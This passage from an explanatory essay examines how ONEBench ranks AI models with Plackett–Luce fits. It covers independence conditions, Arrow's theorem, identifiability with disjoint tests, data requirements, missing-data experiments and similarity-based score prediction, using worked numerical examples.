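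So majorities on such data can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Accuracy also satisfies separability, because the counts of correct answers from two sets of questions can be added together. It satisfies independence too, because a third model doesn't affect how many questions A and B answered correctly.

A fitted ranking can lack all of this. Nobody has reported such a case in ONEBench, so the example here is invented and the conclusions from it are based on reasoning. Suppose three models answer 17 questions as follows.

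| Questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |

A has 9 correct answers, B has 8 and C has 4. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B 9 to 8 and C 9 to 4, and B beats C 4 to 0. Ranking by accuracy or by pairwise majority gives the order A, B, C. If the program drops ties and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining 34 comparisons, the strengths are about 3.18 for A, 3.49 for B and 1 for C. B ranks first because C beat A on four questions but never beat B, which raises B's estimated strength relative to A's.

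Removing C leaves only the 17 comparisons between A and B. A's strength is then 9/8 of B's, so A ranks first. The ranking of the two has flipped, even though every question still orders them the same way.

The result depends on how ties are treated, which the ONEBench paper doesn't specify. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, A has 20 wins, B 18.5 and C 12.5, so A stays first. That rule always reproduces the accuracy ranking when every model has a right or wrong mark on every question. If the program instead compares each correct model with the whole group of incorrect ones, as one function in scorio does, B again ranks first.

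### Two kinds of independence

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is the name of two different conditions, which is why the example seems to contradict the claim that ONEBench satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues rely on the condition stated by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, under which the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever else is on offer. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls Luce's condition a probabilistic version of the other, which comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's condition applies to the method that combines the votes: if each voter orders A and B the same way in two elections, the two results must also order A and B the same way.

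Luce's condition holds inside the probability model. Once A and B have strengths of 3.18 and 3.49, A beats B with probability 0.48 whether or not C takes part. However, C's results helped to determine those strengths, which Arrow's condition rules out, so the fitted ranking lacks Arrow's independence. Ghosh and colleagues' claim that the method is provably robust to irrelevant alternatives is therefore true only of the model's probabilities for fixed strengths, not of the ranking a user receives.

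If results followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, the gap would close with enough data, because the estimates would approach the true strengths whichever AI models were included. Real results may not follow it. In the example, C is right only on questions that B also gets right, as might happen if C were a smaller version of B. ONEBench's pool contains many models related in this way, and anyone can add more.

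### Disagreement among the voters

Arrow proved in 1950 that no method for combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. The method must accept any combination of rankings, and no single task may determine the result. If every task ranks one model above another, the combined ranking must too. The order of any two models must depend only on how the tasks rank those two. The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy on right/wrong questions, because each question only sorts models into two groups, and such rankings are a small part of all possible rankings.

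Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Zhang and Hardt show how this violates independence. In their example, two of three models tie for first place across nine tasks. Adding a fourth model that loses to one leader on all nine tasks and to the other on six breaks the tie, even though the original three models keep the same order on every task.

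They then tested eleven benchmarks of this kind, including three from HELM. For each, they ranked only the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. However, seven of the eleven had just 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the length was two places. Benchmarks whose rankings differed more from task to task tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on the measure. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark becomes less stable as it becomes more diverse.

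Zhang and Hardt did not test Plackett–Luce, and Ghosh and colleagues say their own aim is different. Zhang and Hardt look for a fair compromise between voters who disagree, while Ghosh and colleagues assume that a true ranking exists and try to recover it from noisy votes. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the other main claim for ONEBench, that models specialise and users should test them by domain. The more models specialise, the less sense it makes to assume one true ranking for the whole pool. A ranking for a narrow query is easier to defend, since the samples are more likely to agree.

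Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single ranking can hide how divided users are. They imagine two groups of users who judge six models, *a* to *f*. In the first group, 60% rank the models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The second group has ten equal factions with varied tastes, each of which has *a*, *b* or *c* as its favourite. Every pair of models gets the same head-to-head result in both groups, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks *a*, *b* and *c* at the top both times. These three include every user's favourite in the second group, but they are the three least favourite models of 40% of users in the first.

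The same can happen when the voters are samples. If 60% of the samples for "biology" are about genetics and 40% are about anatomy, and the two subjects rank the models in opposite orders, the combined ranking is the genetics one. Nobody can detect this split from the pairwise totals alone, though an average can hide it just as easily.

Disagreement doesn't always rule out a consistent result. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, look for patterns of votes in which the majority gives a proper ranking and Arrow's other conditions hold. In one, the models can be placed along a single line so that each voter's preference has one peak and declines on either side. In another, any set of models can be split into two blocks so that each voter ranks one block entirely above the other. Both need an odd number of voters. A third is near-unanimity, where any two voters disagree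 on at most one pair of models.

The voters in their study are metrics such as accuracy, running time and answer length, applied to the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. A search found such circles in 51 subjects. But in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects. The majority was always consistent when all three voters were accuracy metrics, but only 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. These rates come mostly from small sets of models, and circles have more chances to appear among ONEBench's 79 or 100 models.

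Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority directly if none of the patterns holds. If the majority gives a consistent order, one can report it. Otherwise one can look for a model that beats every other model or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. ONEBench already stores the sample-level rankings needed for this check, so it could list the pairs of models where the fitted ranking contradicts the majority of samples. A user choosing between A and B in the 17-question example would then see that B ranks first although A answered more questions correctly.

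## Ranking models that were tested on different questions

Most of the examples so far gave every model the same questions, but the models in ONEBench's pool were not all tested on the same ones. Plackett–Luce can still compare two models that have no questions in common, as long as comparisons with other models link them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is probably stronger than C.

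A fitted ranking can be fairer than averaging. Suppose model A takes only a hard test and gets 60%, while model B takes only an easy test and gets 70%. Model C takes both tests, which are equally long, and gets 40% on the hard one and 80% on the easy one. Averaging puts B first, with A and C tied at 60%. But A beat C on the hard test and C beat B on the easy one, so a fitted ranking puts A first, C second and B third.

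### When strengths can be recovered

The links have to exist, though. Suppose A and B take a history test and A beats B on 30 of 40 questions. C and D take a programming test, where C beats D on 240 of 360 questions. No model takes both. If a, b, c and d are the strengths, the likelihood of these results is proportional to

(a/(a + b))³⁰ × (b/(a + b))¹⁰ × (c/(c + d))²⁴⁰ × (d/(c + d))¹²⁰

The best fit makes a three times b and c twice d. Multiplying c and d by the same constant doesn't change how well the strengths fit the data, because the constant cancels in the last two fractions. If A and B have strengths of 3 and 1, C and D could have 20 and 10, which puts both above A, or 0.2 and 0.1, which puts both below B. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, write that in such a case there is "no basis for gauging" the members of one group against those of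 the other.

A program may print a full ranking anyway. The step-by-step fit described earlier starts from each model's share of all wins, which here is 0.075 for A, 0.025 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.3 for D. These shares already have the right ratios within each test, so the program stops there and ranks the models C, D, A, B. C and D rank above A and B only because their test had nine times as many questions. Setting a baseline model's score to zero, as ONEBench does, doesn't help, because that fixes only one constant and this example has two.

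The wins also have to run in both directions between groups of models. *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) assumes that if an arrow is drawn from the loser to the winner of every comparison, one can get from any model to any other by following the arrows. If A and B had also been compared with C and D and won every time, one could tell from the data that A and B were stronger but not by how much, and the fitted gap between the two pairs would grow without limit. Where the condition fails, the paper suggests treating each group of models that meets it separately. Ghosh and colleagues state the same condition for ONEBench but don't report checking it for the samples that a query returns.

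A model that takes both tests can connect the two rankings. Suppose E does exactly as well as B in history and exactly as well as C in programming. B, C and E then get the same strength, with A above them and D below. But this is right only if E's strength relative to the others is the same in both subjects. If E is a specialist programmer, matching E in programming is harder than matching E in history, so C and D rank too low. Results from another model that took both tests would provide a check. If they implied that C was four times as strong as B, one strength per model could not describe the data.

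ONEBench suggests a random guesser as a baseline. The guesser can take every multiple-choice test, so it can link models that were tested on different questions, but the ranking then depends on how many options the questions have. Suppose two models each know 80% of the answers and guess the rest. The one tested on four-option questions gets 85% right and, leaving out ties, beats the guesser 17 times for every loss. The one tested on two-option questions gets 90% right but beats the guesser only nine times for every loss, because the guesser is right half the time. The model that took the four-option test would rank higher, even though the two are equally knowledgeable.

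In ONEBench-LLM, two shared datasets and about nine shared models, such as phi-2 and Llama 3 70B, link HELM's results to those of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A shared dataset can be an unreliable link, though. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a shared archive of test results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because different software ran the test. HELM and the leaderboard each ran MMLU themselves, so a similar discrepancy could move one whole group of models up or down relative to the other.

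### How much data the fit needs

Hajek and colleagues worked out how much data the fit needs when each sample ranks a few models chosen at random. With n models, the total number of results must grow at least in proportion to n, and growth proportional to n × log n is enough. Ghosh and colleagues cite these rates as evidence that their method needs little data. For 100 models, n × log n is about 460, which might suggest that 46 samples with ten models each would be enough.

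But the rates leave out constants, which can be very large. Suppose the logarithms of the 100 strengths lie between −1 and 1, each sample ranks ten models, and the goal is a typical error of about 10% in the strengths. By the formulas of Hajek and colleagues, no unbiased method can guarantee this with fewer than about 13,900 results, and their guarantee for the maximum-likelihood fit starts at about 280 billion. The number actually needed is somewhere in between, and the theory mainly shows how it grows as people add models.

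Constant factors also matter for rank breaking, which splits rankings into pairs. Hajek and colleagues prove that this method is nearly optimal, in that the data it needs also grows in proportion to n × log n. But Maystre and Grossglauser simulated 64 rankings of 1,024 competitors, cut them into smaller groups, and found that splitting the groups into pairs gave clearly larger errors than fitting the group rankings directly. The difference grew with group size.

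The theory also assumes that each sample ranks a random set of models, so that every large group of models has many comparisons with the rest. In ONEBench's pool, which models answered a question depended on its source benchmark. A medical query might return 900 questions from MedQA, which only HELM's models answered, and 100 from MMLU. Another 900 MedQA questions would add almost no information about how HELM's models compare with the leaderboard's.

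### Deleting results at random

Ghosh and colleagues tested how well their method works with missing data by deleting some from their four leaderboards. In one experiment they removed whole samples, so every model lost the same questions. In another they removed a random part of the measurements on each sample, so different models lost different questions. They increased the missing share from 0 to 99%, fitted a new ranking each time, and compared it with the ranking by average score on the full data.

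In both experiments, the Plackett–Luce ranking stayed about as accurate with 95% of the data missing as with none missing. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that 5% of the data is enough for an accurate ranking, which would make testing up to 20 times cheaper. They also deleted measurements from the simulated data described earlier, using the widest spacing between systems. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings and the true ranking.

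| Measurements missing | ONEBench | LMArena method | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Large tests can lose most of their questions without much harm, whatever the method. The datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard have about 28,000 questions, so keeping 5% leaves about 1,400. A model's accuracy on 1,400 random questions has a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points. As mentioned earlier, *Metabench* cut a nearly identical collection even further.

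Neither experiment compares Plackett–Luce with a plain average of the remaining scores, though this would have been easy to add, so neither shows that Plackett–Luce is responsible for the stability. All models still have the same questions when whole samples are removed. When single results are removed at random, each model keeps a fair selection of them, so its average is still a good estimate of its full score.

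The 20-fold reduction also depends on having many questions. If the biochemist's query finds 200 samples on immunology, a twentieth is only ten. In the earlier comparison with random draws, even 100 samples gave a noticeably different ranking from the full pool.

It's also unclear what Ghosh and colleagues removed when they deleted parts of samples, since they write "measurements" in one place and "comparisons" in another. If 100 models answer a question, removing 95% of the answers leaves five models and ten comparisons, whereas removing 95% of the comparisons leaves almost 250 and requires answers from nearly all of the models.

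The simulation suggests the milder kind of deletion, which removes comparisons rather than individual scores. If 99% of the individual scores were gone, a measurement covering 100 models would have one score left on average, and most measurements would have too few scores to make a comparison. A tau of 0.89 would then be surprisingly high. If the deletion removed comparisons instead, the experiment shows that the fit works with few comparisons, but not that testers can run fewer models on each question.

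### Plackett–Luce against the plain average

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, compared Plackett–Luce with a plain average when every model had answered the same questions. For each of seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, they used the results of 30 models to choose a tenth of the questions. They ranked other models by their answers to those questions and compared these rankings with the ones from the full benchmarks.

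They chose the questions in two ways. An algorithm called mRMR selects questions that are informative about the overall score but don't duplicate one another. A random search tries 10,000 subsets and keeps the one that predicts overall scores best. They also tried kernel ridge regression, which learns from the 30 models how to weight single questions and pairs of questions when predicting the overall score. The table gives tau for each combination.

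| Ranking method | Questions chosen by mRMR | Questions chosen by random search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.825 | 0.760 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.806 | 0.735 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.822 | 0.779 |

Plackett–Luce came last of the three both times, though not by much. On the mRMR questions, it put 9.7% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.8% for the plain average. Bowyer and colleagues explain that Plackett–Luce adds little to the raw scores when it has no missing results to make up for.

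Counting each tie as half a win would have given the same ranking as the plain average. Bowyer and colleagues counted only the comparisons in which one model was right and the other wrong, so their ranking can differ from the one given by averaging. The target ranking was also an average, which gives averaging an advantage.

This weakens the argument about costs, because someone who saves money by running every model on the same small set of questions can average the scores instead of using Plackett–Luce. It doesn't count against using Plackett–Luce on incomplete data, as ONEBench does.

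The regression methods can be less accurate when the models being ranked are stronger than those used for training. Bowyer and colleagues also trained the methods on models from the bottom half of the ranking and tested them on the top 30%. Tau fell from 0.84 to 0.51 for kernel ridge regression with mRMR questions, but barely changed for a plain average over random questions, from 0.77 to 0.76. New models are often stronger than older ones, so a leaderboard would face this situation regularly.

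### Gaps in real collections

The gaps in real collections differ from those made by random deletion. Every Eval Ever, the archive that Batzner and colleagues describe, had results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. Contributors can include results for individual questions but don't have to.

Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined the part with question-level results, which covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. (The HELM benchmark is not named after Hayden Helm, and this Ghosh is Avijit Ghosh, not Adhiraj Ghosh of ONEBench.)

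Deleting 95% of the answers to the leaderboard's 28,000 questions at random would still leave any two models with about 70 questions in common. In Every Eval Ever, the missing answers are grouped by task. On 26 of 33 tasks, the models that took part had answered almost exactly the same questions, so a model has usually answered either all of a task's questions or none of them. Two models with no shared benchmark may still be linked through other models, but their comparison then depends on how well strengths carry over between benchmarks.

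The gaps also follow a pattern. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often in the archive. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table. Merging duplicates and dropping the emptiest rows and columns raised this to 23.3%, but popular models and benchmarks were still over-represented.

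Whether missing results bias a ranking depends on why they are missing. If testers give strong models only hard questions, a plain average would score those models too low. Plackett–Luce can avoid this bias because it compares models on the same question, and a hard question is hard for all of them.

The fit is biased when results are missing because of how a model did. Suppose A beats B on 75 of 100 programming questions and loses to B on 75 of 100 law questions. With all 200 results, the fit gives them equal strength. If A's developer publishes only the programming results, the fit makes A three times as strong as B. Ten times as many programming questions would only make this wrong estimate look more certain. The same bias can arise without any intent to mislead, if a tester stops testing a model on an expensive benchmark because the model is doing badly.

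ONEBench has no obvious protection against this, since contributors choose which sample-level rankings to add. A more demanding experiment would remove whole datasets from some models' results, preferably the datasets on which those models did worst, and compare Plackett–Luce with the plain average. The existing leaderboards have all the data needed.

### Predicting scores from answers to similar questions

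Helm and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need shared questions, because it compares what models answered when the questions were merely similar. It measures similarity with an embedding model, as ONEBench's search does. It then pairs every answer from one model with every answer from another and calculates how similar the two models are:

Σ (question similarity × answer similarity) ÷ Σ (question similarity)

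Suppose there are only two pairs of answers. In the first, the questions have a similarity of 0.9 and the answers 0.8. In the second, the questions have a similarity of 0.1 and the answers 0.2. The similarity between the models is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74, with the first pair getting 90% of the weight because its questions are more alike. The method uses the similarities between models to place them all on an eight-dimensional map. It then predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of its five nearest neighbours.

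Helm and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks from HELM with 93 models, and on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever with 45 models. For a model with a few answers on a task, they compared the map with the model's score on those answers. For a model with no answers on a task, they compared the map with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, which fills gaps in a table of scores by assuming that two numbers per model explain most of the differences. They also combined the map with each of these methods. The table gives the average error in points out of 100.

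| Answers available on the task | Method | HELM | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Score on that answer | 29.2 | 22.4 |
| One | Combined with the map | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Eight | Score on those answers | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Eight | Combined with the map | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| None | Filling gaps from other scores | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| None | Combined with the map | 10.0 | 6.9 |

The map helps most when there is very little data, but with eight answers per HELM task, the map alone had an error of 10.9 points, worse than simply scoring the eight answers. On HELM tasks with no answers, the gain of half a point was not statistically significant. For each prediction, the researchers left out all other models from the same developer, so the errors might be smaller in normal use. But they too created gaps by deleting data at random, and they acknowledge that real gaps depend on a model's developer, release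 date and expected performance.

From a predicted score, the biochemist could learn that a model would probably get about 70% on an immunology test it has never taken, not only that it ranks third. The method can also give an estimate when no chain of wins connects two models, by assuming that models with similar answers have similar scores. That assumption might fail for a small model trained to imitate the style of a larger one. Researchers can test it by hiding known scores and predicting them, whereas no amount of data from the separate history and programming tests could determine the missing constant.

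The method needs the text of the models' answers, which ONEBench's rankings don't include. Its errors of 7 to 10 points on tests a model hasn't taken are also too large for it to separate models of similar ability. Helm and colleagues measured errors in scores, not rankings, and did not compare the method with Plackett–Luce, so it is unclear which of the two would rank the models better.
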